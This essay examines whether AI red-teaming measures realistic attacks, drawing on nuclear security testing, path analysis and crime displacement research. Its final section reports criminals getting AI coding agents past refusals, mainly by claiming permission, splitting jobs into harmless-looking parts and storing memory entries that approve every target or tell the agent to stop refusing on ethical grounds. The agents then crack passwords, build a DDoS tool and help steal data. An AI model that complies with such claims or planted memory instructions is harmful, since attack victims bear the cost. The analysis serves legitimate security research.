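# Does AI red-teaming test the attacks real adversaries would use?

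## What AI red-teaming tests, and the charge against it

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker. A red team looks for a way in, as an enemy, burglar or spy would, and tells the defenders what it found. Armies did this first. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the practice to computers in the 1980s to check the security of classified systems. In cybersecurity the term now has a fairly settled meaning. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes it as people with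 hacking skills trying to get past the defences of a specific physical or digital target. They may exploit a software flaw, deceive an employee or enter through an unlocked door.

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. The US government's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that this definition leaves open which flaws to look for, who should look, with what resources, and what should happen afterwards.

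An AI red team usually starts by choosing requests that the model should refuse, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. Testers, who may be employees, outside experts, crowdworkers or another language model, then write prompts intended to get an answer anyway. A judge, also a person or a model, decides whether each answer contains the forbidden material. The team reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produced such material.

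*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how the wording of instructions affects automated red-teaming. The experiment started with five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each version, a standard procedure refined the prompts, and a separate model judged the replies of five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. The attacker, procedure and judge stayed the same throughout, but the success rate varied with the wording of the instructions. It tended to be higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. Two teams can therefore get different success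 rates from the same model without either making a mistake, because the rate depends on the test as well as the model.

### What a success rate leaves out

In an invented example, a team tries 50 forbidden requests in four phrasings each, which makes 200 attempts. The judge marks 12 answers as forbidden, so the attack success rate is 12/200, or 6%. If those 12 answers fall across ten of the requests, it is equally correct to say that the model gave forbidden answers to 10 of the 50 requests, or 20%.

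The 6% figure is also not the chance that a determined person gets through, because that person can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance, someone who tried 20 times would have a 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. The chance is lower if some requests never work, or if the company bans the account after the fifth try, as may happen. It is higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

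The rate's arithmetic matters less than what the rate leaves out. The judge in this example checked whether an answer was forbidden but not whether it was useful, so a garbled recipe with a missing step counts the same as a correct one. The rate also excludes the hours, skill and money an attack takes, any accounts the attacker loses, and any comparison with what the attacker could have obtained elsewhere. That comparison is missing from the stock test question, how to build a bomb. Feffer and colleagues noted in 2024 that testers use it by default even though Wikipedia and popular fiction contain related information. Developers say their models should not answer it, so an answer proves that the safeguard is brittle. Whether the answer puts anyone in more danger depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with a given AI system than with the best alternative.

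Benchmarks sometimes use outdated rules about what a model should refuse. *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a talk at the 2025 workshop *Data in Generative Models* at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, says that success rates are often an artefact of changes in the models. Developers have moved away from judgmental refusals, while many benchmarks still follow stricter rules than current industry policies do. A benchmark can then count an attack as successful when the model answered as its developer intended. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, see a general decline in rigour in this field. Researchers struggled to evaluate defences properly even on "toy" problems such as small perturbations of an input, and general-purpose language models have made that harder.

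### Jailbreaks and other ways in

Most of these tests look for jailbreaks, a word with two senses. In the broad sense, a jailbreak is any prompt that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold, where a safeguard is any measure against misuse, from trained refusals to account bans. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way, for forcing a model to produce content against its safety policies. In the narrow sense, a jailbreak is an engineered prompt, such as one that gives the model a fictional role to play, hides a request in an encoding, or includes a string of characters that an optimisation program found.

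Someone who falsely tells a model that a company has hired them to test its network is jailbreaking it in the broad sense of the term, but not in the narrow sense, which covers only engineered prompts. Two people could therefore read the same logs and reach different conclusions about how often attackers jailbreak models, with the one who counts lies finding far more cases.

Prompts are also only one way to get at a model's abilities, and the other ways depend on how the developer supplies the model. With API access, a user's program sends requests to a model that runs on the company's machines, so the company can log them, screen them and cut the user off. Companies often screen with a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model privately and alter it. The developer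 sees none of this use and, as Sinha and colleagues observe, cannot repair a weakness after release. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which is further training that can change its behaviour, including its tendency to refuse requests.

To cover all this, a tester needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what resources they have and what they can reach. The tester can then work out an attack path, the full sequence of steps from the attacker's starting point to the harm. The path may or may not include a jailbreak.

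### What the research covers

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming to see which stages of an attack exercise each group reported. A cyber exercise begins with a pre-engagement stage, in which the team and its client agree on goals, threat model and rules. The team then scans the target for things it can reach, analyses which of them are vulnerable, and exploits what it has found. None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. All of them reported an attack on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did.

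Part of the gap on the AI side reflects who writes the papers, since an academic who tests a model through an API has no client to negotiate with and no network to scan. Companies also publish only some of what they do, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), on Microsoft's practice, describes the aim as emulating real attacks on end-to-end systems. Still, an intruder who steals a password, finds a company's AI agent behind it and uses the agent to attack the company's files has exploited both kinds of weakness, and neither set of papers describes a red team that did the same.

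CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* also criticizes the vocabulary, saying that prompt hacking is closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming in the cybersecurity sense. The opposing view is that AI systems differ in kind from other software and that AI red teams should stick to problems specific to AI. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't separate AI problems from software problems. That seems right, but it shows only that someone has to test where the AI connects to other software, not that one team has to do all the testing.

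The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues examined how red-teaming was done in 104 research papers and in six exercises run by or on behalf of AI developers and DEF CON, on models that included GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. The assumed attacker varied between papers. In some, the attacker can only type prompts, while in others they can poison the training data or run a second copy of the model without its safety training. In the exercises, crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and reached the models only through APIs. They tended to stay with the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Expert teams had more freedom, and in two cases they had six or seven months. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led a developer to hold back the model.

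The survey also discusses "security theater", an older term for measures that reassure people without protecting them. Feffer and colleagues say only that invoking red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on theater. They also found that testers in each of the six exercises uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they conceded that they could not see everything companies do in private.

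Some of the criticism comes from people who write jailbreak papers. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post by Javier Rando of ETH Zurich for the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares the field to the competition for small gains on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. A typical paper varies a known trick and reports a 5% higher success rate. Rando would rather see attacks that expose a weakness nobody knew about. Colleagues objected that incremental work trains people who may later do better, and Rando largely agreed. They also said that deployed systems are becoming harder to break. Rando accepted this too, but he attributed most of the added difficulty to systems being closed and having many components, and he held that no one has solved the worst case.

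### The precedent from older machine learning

The concern that researchers study different attacks from the ones real adversaries use is older than chatbots. For about a decade, research on the security of machine learning focused on gradients. A gradient measures how each small change to an input would change the model's output. An attacker who has it can work out which few pixels to alter so that a detector passes a fake login page as harmless. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, presented at a conference in early 2023, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for people who do this outside laboratories.

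The researchers obtained records from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers read about 4,600 of those until they had 100 that someone might have altered to fool a machine. The tricks were crude. Of the 100 pages, 25 restyled the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, and 16 left the name out. Phishers have used several of these methods for decades to defeat text recognition.

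Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page whether its maker computed gradients or guessed. On the slides for their talk, under the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)". They also sampled only pages the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed any really successful gradient attack, which would have left the detector confident in the wrong answer. The finding is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and work, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are absent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, still cites the earlier paper for the lack of any concrete case, which suggests that no well-known counterexample has turned up since.

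Meanwhile, research had moved in the opposite direction. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against those attacks, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% evaluated on images and 5% on malware, phishing or intrusion detection. A fifth included experiments on real systems. Only three, according to the slides, gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

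A phishing contest from 2021 shows why that last omission matters. Contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, and the organisers ranked perfect scores by the number of queries sent. The winning pair used 320 queries, about half the 608 used by the lone contestant in third place. But the lone contestant finished by day 12, while the winners made their last submission on day 42. The winners had deliberately waited to see what their rivals would do, so the dates overstate how much work they did. Even so, a criminal who needed money soon might well prefer the third-place method.

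Real defences also include more than a model. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam protection first checks whether a script is acting, then whether the account is fake or stolen, then whether its behaviour is abnormal, and finally whether the content breaks the rules. Laboratory attacks mostly target that last check. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt and Ahmed (2024) blame this on a habit of assuming that the attacker can get past any defence outside the model, which produces attacks that "map poorly" to real situations.

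This carries over to chatbots less neatly than the slogan suggests. A jailbreak in the broad sense takes no calculation, since it can be as simple as typing a lie. The optimised jailbreak is the closest equivalent of the gradient attack, and the false claim of permission may be the closest equivalent of the blurry logo. *How (not) to hack AI?* makes roughly the same distinction. It argues that too much of the literature is about optimised attacks, and that researchers have mostly ignored people who wear a model down over a long conversation, whom it calls a very prevalent class of adversary. On that account, real attackers do jailbreak models, but the tests have been trying the wrong jailbreaks. People usually have a stronger charge against red-teaming in mind.

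### The charge

It runs like this:

1. Red-team tests of AI concentrate on jailbreaks.
2. Capable attackers have cheaper paths to the same harm.
3. Attackers take the best path open to them.
4. So a low jailbreak rate does not show that the risk is low.

The conclusion follows, but it does not show that the risk is high or that the tests are worthless. Jailbreaks may be hard only because developers found and blocked the easy ones, so attackers may avoid them because the defenses work or because jailbreaks are irrelevant to their goals. Similarly, a high jailbreak rate shows little about risk if the answers are in any library.

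Surveys of published work support the first premise, that tests concentrate on jailbreaks, fairly well. They cannot settle whether it also holds for companies' private tests, which matter most, but the companies' test plans would. The premise would be false of those tests if they regularly included stolen accounts, altered open-weight models or a job split among several systems, and true if they covered only prompts.

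The claim that capable adversaries have easier paths will appeal to people who have worked in security. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) draws a comparison with cryptography, where finding a flaw in the software is much easier than breaking the mathematics, and argues that a thief who wants a model will likewise do better to hack the computer that stores it than to reconstruct it through clever queries. That argument is about stealing a model, though, and someone who wants a model's help with a crime has other options. Testing the claim for that person would require attempting the same task by several paths and comparing the money, time and skill each takes and the quality of the result. The claim gains support if a freely downloaded model or a web search gives as much help for less money, time or skill. It fails wherever the best model offers something no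 alternative does and its safeguards are the main obstacle. It could easily hold for phishing emails and fail for biological weapons, or hold for a government's hackers and fail for a beginner, so it depends partly on who counts as "capable".

The claim that attackers take the best path is a truism if "best" just means whichever path they took. To test it, researchers have to estimate the resources each path requires before looking at what attackers do. Displacement, in which attackers who meet a refusal promptly move to a more permissive model, would support the claim. Attackers who spend weeks on a worse method out of habit, or because they have never heard of the better one, would be evidence against it. Such attackers surely exist, so the claim can at most describe a tendency, probably a stronger one among professionals.

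Evidence of this last kind comes from prompt logs, account bans, incident reports and court files, and each of these records misses certain kinds of cases. An AI company's logs, for example, cover only the people who typed into its model. They omit anyone who downloaded a different model and ran it at home, or who didn't use AI at all.

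## How nuclear sites and locks are tested

Nuclear security has a similar shortage of evidence. Attacks on American nuclear plants are too rare to show how attackers behave, so the government decides in advance what kind of attacker a plant must be able to stop. Regulators call this threat model the design basis threat. The law requires a plant's owner to defend against that attacker, but not against a stronger one.

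The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial plants, has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The public text, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the Code of Federal Regulations, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and who know which equipment to hit. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers. They may come in one group or through several entrances at once, and they may have help from an insider, who either passes on information or disables alarms and joins the fighting. The text also covers cyberattacks and bombs in vehicles and boats. The NRC keeps the number of attackers secret. The attacker in the text is a composite, whereas in some tests of banks, testers imitate particular criminal groups.

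*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined how the NRC revised its description of the attackers that plants must defend against after the attacks of September 11, 2001. NRC staff studied intelligence reports and based the number of attackers partly on the size of terrorist cells around the world. They then showed a draft to the nuclear industry, which objected that some of the weapons were too expensive to defend against, or that only an enemy state would use them. The staff removed some of these weapons. The commissioners, who made the final decision, left out two weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use.

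NRC officials told GAO that the staff made the changes because of further analysis of intelligence, not because of the industry's objections. GAO did not show otherwise, but it said the process made it look as though the industry had helped choose the attacker its plants had to defend against. It also found that the commissioners had no written criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop. Some limit is necessary because no company can fight off an army, but a plant that passes has shown only that it can handle the attacker the NRC settled on.

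### Mock assaults

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests plants against this attacker by staging assaults on them. It has done so since 1991, at first about every eight years per site and now every three, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Inspectors look for weak points in the plant's security plan and design commando-style attacks to exploit them. A specially trained force then attacks, and the plant's guards try to keep it away from key equipment. Military advisers help judge both sides. The plant knows the date in advance because it needs one set of guards for the exercise and another to keep protecting the plant.

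Many plants used to fail these tests even with advance notice. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter nuclear security, reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating by 1998. At 27 of them, or 47%, the mock attackers simulated destroying enough equipment to cause a meltdown, even though owners had strengthened their security for the tests. Lyman puts the recent failure rate at five to ten percent. The NRC made its mock attackers stronger over that period, so the improvement is probably real.

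*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April 2026 to stop leading the assaults by 2028. Plants will run the exercises themselves while the NRC observes. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that this will add realism because plants know their own buildings best, and that the NRC will still choose the target. The NRC will also stop labelling the outcomes "effective" or "ineffective", which Groom thinks will get both sides to concentrate on learning. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) adds that the agency keeps the right to review and approve scenarios, and that all security inspections together will take about half the resources they used to.

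Lyman objects that a plant running its own test has many chances to bias the result. David Orrik, who led the mock assaults in the 1990s, called a similar industry proposal at the time "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Groom has a point about knowledge, particularly because the official attacker may have an insider's help. But the NRC could have plant staff brief the mock attackers without handing the exercise to people who want the guards to win.

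The definition of a successful attack may change too. In June 2026 the agency proposed new security rules in *Modernizing Security Requirements*, with the stated aim of efficiency. According to Lyman, a meltdown as severe as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident would no longer count as sabotage under the proposed rule if projected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits. If that is right, a plant that fails a test under the current rule could pass under the new one with the same guards and the same assault.

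### Finding the most vulnerable route

A mock assault is expensive and tries only a few routes. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) puts the cost at $50,000 to $85,000 per test at one weapons plant. Analysts therefore work out on paper which routes to test. Much of their method comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory.

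The first step is to list the routes an attacker could take. The International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, teaching material that Sandia used in 2007, has the analyst draw the site as a series of nested areas with the target in the middle. A layer of protection separates each area from the next, and each layer has one or more ways through it, such as a gate, fence, door or wall. The analyst assigns each way through a delay (the time an attacker needs to get through) and a chance of detection. The course's sample site has six layers with two, three, three, two, two and one ways through, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 72 routes to the target. A thief also has to get out, possibly by a different route, so theft has 72 × 72 = 5,184 possible combinations of routes in and out.

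Computers can rank that many paths. *SAVI*, a 1988 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a program for personal computers that analysed every path in such a diagram. The program was then the Energy Department's standard tool for analysing attacks by outsiders. PathTrace, a more recent Sandia tool, identifies the most vulnerable, quickest and stealthiest paths.

The calculation for a single route is simple enough that Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, put it on a pocket calculator. For a route with one sensor:

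chance of interruption = chance of detection × chance that the alarm reaches the guards × chance that the guards arrive in time

"In time" means before the attacker finishes. If the route has several sensors, each later one matters only when the earlier ones have failed to raise an alarm. Let *a* be the chance that a sensor raises an alarm (detection × communication) and *r* the chance that guards who get that alarm arrive in time. For three sensors, the chance of interruption is then

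a₁r₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂r₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃r₃

Bennett and Sasser work through the case of a saboteur who wants to destroy a vital component. The saboteur takes 2 minutes to get through the fence, 2 minutes to cross open ground, 3 minutes to break through the outer door, 30 seconds to walk down a corridor, 3 minutes to break through an inner door, and 6 seconds to reach the component and destroy it. A camera covers the open ground and may spot the saboteur halfway across. Each door has a sensor that goes off when the saboteur gets through. An alarm reaches the guards 90% of the time, and they need about 4 minutes to arrive.

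| Sensor | Chance of detection | Chance of an alarm | Minutes left for the saboteur | Chance that guards arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30% | 27% | 7.6 | nearly 100% |
| Outer door | 97% | 87% | 3.6 | 13% |
| Inner door | 97% | 87% | 0.1 | almost nil |

After the outer-door alarm, the guards need 4 minutes and have 3.6, but they still have a 13% chance of arriving in time because all the times in the method vary around their averages. The camera adds 0.27 to the chance of interruption, the outer door adds 0.73 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 0.08, and the inner door adds nothing. The total is 0.35, even though two sensors on the route almost never miss.

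The inner door's sensor would score 97% if tested alone, but it is useless on this route because it goes off only six seconds before the saboteur finishes. Making both door sensors perfect would raise the chance of interruption only from 35.2% to 35.4%. Bennett and Sasser show that a camera that detects 80% of intruders would raise it to 75%. Keeping the poor camera but getting the guards there in 2 minutes would raise it to 91%, because the outer door's alarm would then come early enough.

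The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* defines the critical detection point as the last sensor that still leaves the guards enough time to respond. It multiplies the chance that the guards interrupt the attack by the chance that they win the fight, a factor Bennett and Sasser leave out. The site's overall rating is the result for its most vulnerable route.

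These ratings depend on accurate inputs, including the chance of detection that the analyst must supply for each sensor in its actual surroundings. The diagram also includes only the routes that somebody thought to draw. By 2007, Sandia's teachers were using the term "now-discredited" for the shortcut of taking a path's overall rating straight from a computer model. Analysts were by then expected to turn the worst paths into detailed attack plans and simulate those, sometimes with live exercises.

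Path analysis can also show attackers changing their plans. *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) considers an intruder who can hack the network that runs a site's sensors before going in. Some invented figures show how the paper's preferred method works. Suppose the physical defences stop 60% of intruders when the sensors work, but only 20% after a hacker has switched them off. If the network keeps out a quarter of hackers, hacking first succeeds 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the time, compared with 40% for simply breaking in, so the intruder will hack first. Once the network keeps out more than half of hackers, hacking first succeeds less than 40% of the time and the intruder leaves the network alone. Spending more money on the network then gives no further protection against this intruder.

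That change of route is displacement. Gordon and Wyss also tried a method that averaged the hacked and unhacked cases together, so it could not show the change. They preferred the first method partly for that reason, and they advised sites to keep their physical and network security in balance.

### Two failures at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. It belongs to the Department of Energy, which has its own design basis threat and runs its own tests. In June 2003 the site staged four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them, but the guards won all four. The site manager became suspicious and started an inquiry.

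The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found that two of the participating guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both said that this had not affected what they did. The inspectors watched the simulations themselves, concluded that a guard who had seen them could tell from the opening moves which attack was under way, and judged the results tainted. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports that an executive of Wackenhut, the guards' employer, saw nothing wrong and told reporters that nobody would have complained if the guards had lost as expected. That is probably true, which suggests that a leak might have gone unnoticed if it had produced a more plausible score.

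The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, and whether there would be a diversion. Managers had also swapped in the best-prepared guards and kept extra armed ones on standby. By their account, some guards had disabled the laser gear that registers simulated fatal shots, either by taking out the batteries or by smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline. The inspectors found no documents to support or refute this testimony, and two employees named by witnesses denied giving guards any secret information. The inspectors still found the accounts "credible and compelling". At a commercial plant, GAO also saw a lapse that may have given guards useful knowledge of a coming mock attack.

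One recommendation was for officials to consider whether the same contractor should both plan the tests and defend the site in them. The NRC's 2026 reform moves commercial plants closer to combining the two roles.

Nine years later, real intruders got into Y-12. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three anti-nuclear activists cut through three fences into the high-security area. They spray-painted slogans on the building that stores bomb-grade uranium and splashed it with human blood, as Huotari (2012) reported in *Y-12 camera didn't work, hammering trespassers mistaken for maintenance*. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the guards responded to several alarms. One officer checked with a movable camera, which site rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the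 intruders although they were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. A fixed camera covering that spot had been broken for about six months. When the activists beat on the wall with a hammer, officers took them for maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive noticed them only when they walked up to the vehicle and surrendered.

Gordon and Wyss divide detection into three steps: the sensor works, its signal reaches the alarm station, and somebody judges the alarm correctly. The chance of detection is the product of the three probabilities, so it is close to zero if the guards ignore alarms. A review in May 2012 had concluded that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders, but the inspector general's office noted that the review had covered only the alarm system. Y-12's good ratings rested largely on reports that contractors wrote about themselves.

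The break-in shows that guards who train against commandos can still miss three protesters with a hammer. Guards expect an attack during a mock assault, but on an ordinary night at Y-12 they expected another false alarm. A senior official thought that false alarms and constant stopgaps for broken equipment may have made them complacent. The break-in does not prove that terrorists could have taken the uranium, because the activists never got inside the building and nobody knows how the guards would have done against people who were shooting at them.

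According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the department then began an inspection in late August that combined exercises with a test of the guards' knowledge. The inspector general's office confirmed that the knowledge test had also leaked, and that many captains, lieutenants and officers had received it in advance, with the answers.

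### Locks and burglars

Locks are a simpler case. Picking a lock on a workbench shows how well it resists picking, and standards for high-security locks set a minimum time that a lock must resist. These standards usually cover drilling and prying too, but they don't test the rest of the house, where a burglar may be able to get in through an open window.

Burglars don't need lock picks to walk through an unlocked door or kick one in. The FBI's *Crime in the United States, 2019* reports that burglars used force in about 56% of the burglaries that police recorded and got in without force in about 38%. The rest were failed attempts to force a way in.

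But the police figures can't show how rare lock-picking is. The FBI's reporting rules count known use of picks as force, in the same category as a smashed window, and a skilled picker may leave no trace. Burglars may also choose windows because the locks are good. The police data are therefore a good reason to check windows as well, but not to stop testing locks.

Roger Johnston, a physicist, led teams at Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories that looked for weaknesses in security devices. In *Being Vulnerable to the Threat of Confusing Threats with Vulnerabilities* (2010), he separates threats (who might attack and why) from vulnerabilities (the weaknesses they could use). Identifying threats is largely guesswork about people who may not exist, whereas vulnerabilities already exist and can be found. Johnston argues that defenders who know their weaknesses may be safe even if they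 are wrong about who will attack, but those who study only the threats are probably in trouble.

This is a reasonable defence of jailbreak research. A jailbreak found without any particular criminal in mind is still a real weakness, and an unexpected attacker may use it. But Johnston also says that any security system has far more weaknesses than anyone will ever find. Defenders who cannot fix everything need some idea of what attackers will do in order to decide what to fix first.

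### The weakest-link model

A small model with invented figures shows how the same reasoning applies to AI. Several paths lead to the same harm, and success is worth 100 to the attacker. A path's net return is its chance of success × 100, minus its cost. The attacker takes the path with the highest net return, which is the weakest link, or gives up if every path would lose money. The weakest link need not be the path most likely to succeed, since a less reliable path can have a higher net return if it costs less.

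| Path | Cost | Chance of success | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak a closed model | 10 | 50% | 40 |
| Alter an open-weight model | 5 | 30% | 25 |
| Use no AI | 2 | 10% | 8 |
| Jailbreak the closed model after hardening | 30 | 5% | −25 |

At first, attackers jailbreak the closed model and succeed half the time. The developer then hardens it, so a jailbreak costs 30 and works 5% of the time. The red team correctly reports that jailbreaks succeed 90% less often. But attackers alter an open-weight model instead, and their success rate falls only from 50% to 30%, a reduction of 40%.

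The gap between those two reductions depends on the attackers' alternatives. If the altered open model works only 12% of the time, its net return is 7, less than the 8 from using no AI. Attackers then drop AI and succeed 10% of the time, so the same hardening now cuts their success by 80%. No safeguard on an AI model could cut it further, because these attackers aren't using one.

The reduction also depends on attackers' skill. Suppose attackers who use the open model still succeed 30% of the time, but only 30% of attackers know how to alter it, and the rest go without AI. Average success is then 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%, a reduction of 68%. A jailbreak test would give the same result in all three cases.

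A jailbreak test can also miss an improvement. If the developer makes jailbreaking more laborious, so that it costs 26 but still works half the time, its net return falls to 24. Attackers then switch to the open model, which returns 25, and their success rate drops to 30%. A red team that reported only the jailbreak's success rate, which is still 50%, would conclude that the work had achieved nothing.

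The model assumes that attackers know all these figures and promptly act on them, which real criminals often don't. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. It found displacement in 26% of the possible comparisons. In 27% it found the opposite, with crime also falling where nobody had added protection. Displacement may be more common online, since switching to another AI model probably takes less effort than finding another neighbourhood to burgle, but these results are a reason not to assume it will happen. Some attackers also want something they can't get elsewhere. The activists at Y-12 were protesting against nuclear weapons, so an easier target unconnected to those weapons would have been of little use to them.

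### Where the analogy fails

A nuclear site has a fixed perimeter and a known target, so an analyst can walk the fence, count the doors and time how long each takes to break. Sandia's sample site has 72 paths. No one could make a similar count for an AI model, because it has many users and many possible harms, each with its own routes, and someone can invent a new route overnight. Guards can also treat anyone who climbs the fence as an intruder, but a chatbot has to answer strangers, and a question about poisons may come from a nurse, a novelist or someone planning to poison a person.

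Delay is also less useful for protecting an open-weight model than a nuclear site. At a nuclear site, a door that holds for three minutes gives guards time to arrive. When someone alters an open-weight model at home, no guards will respond, so an obstacle only adds to the time and resources they need. Delay is more useful on a company's own service, where staff may notice repeated attempts and close the account.

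The largest difference is who controls the routes. A plant's owner can strengthen whichever route is weakest, so it is fair to rate the plant by that route. An AI developer controls only the routes through its own models and cannot repair a rival's open-weight model or remove chemistry books from libraries. A weakest-route rating makes sense for a government that wants to know how exposed the public is. For a single developer, a fairer measure is how far attackers' success rate falls when the developer closes its own route. In the three versions of the model above, it fell by 20, 40 and 34 percentage points.

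## What criminals typed to AI models

Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini let a language model write software and run commands on the user's computer, and they leave a log of what the user typed. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published a study of prompt logs from machines that attackers had used. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The logs show which attack paths some criminals took and how the models responded.

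Talos sorted the activity into three kinds: writing malicious software, running frauds and other schemes on a larger scale, and looking for flaws in other people's systems. The third kind is hard to judge from a log because honest researchers type much the same things as thieves. Many companies pay a reward, or bug bounty, to outsiders who report flaws. One workspace, whose owner appeared to be legitimate, contained a file listing which systems a real bounty programme allowed people to test and which were off limits.

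Talos found that operators usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Many said they owned the equipment. Others said they were hunting for bug bounties or playing capture-the-flag, a contest in which hackers break into systems the organisers set up for them. One Chinese-speaking operator kept describing the work as a contest while the model looked for ways to watch live surveillance cameras without an account. Operators also split jobs into harmless-looking parts, but Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate trickery.

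Some operators wrote into the program's memory that they had already approved every target. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* appears to cover one of these operators, since the stored instructions have nearly the same wording. The operator, a Russian speaker, ran a Telegram channel aimed at American conspiracy believers and used Google's Gemini to write posts, manage servers and guess passwords. Gemini accepted the operator's claim to be an authorized tester and saved it to a file that it reloaded at the start of every session. The operator later had it save an instruction to stop refusing on ethical grounds. Trend Micro counted 29 cracked administrator accounts, at least one infiltrated company and at least one emptied cryptocurrency wallet.

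The models did not accept every user's claims. Talos found that in some of a Brazilian operator's sessions, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorization. In other sessions, it helped the same operator with password attacks after the operator briefly claimed to own the site. In one of these attacks, the model tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked.

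The pattern was similar in separate logs from break-ins at Mexican government agencies around the end of 2025. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty. Claude at first treated instructions to delete logs and stay hidden as warning signs, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* reports that Claude often refused when a prompt named a government body as the target, but the attacker succeeded after repeated attempts. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have counted the safeguard as successful.

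### The botnet and the mailing list

One operator in the Talos logs wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until nobody else can reach it. The operator told the model that the tool would test the protection of home networks. The model asked about the targets, accepted the answers and built the tool. The operator then complained that bots were not connecting properly, and soon mentioned Android televisions. The operator seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 of them.

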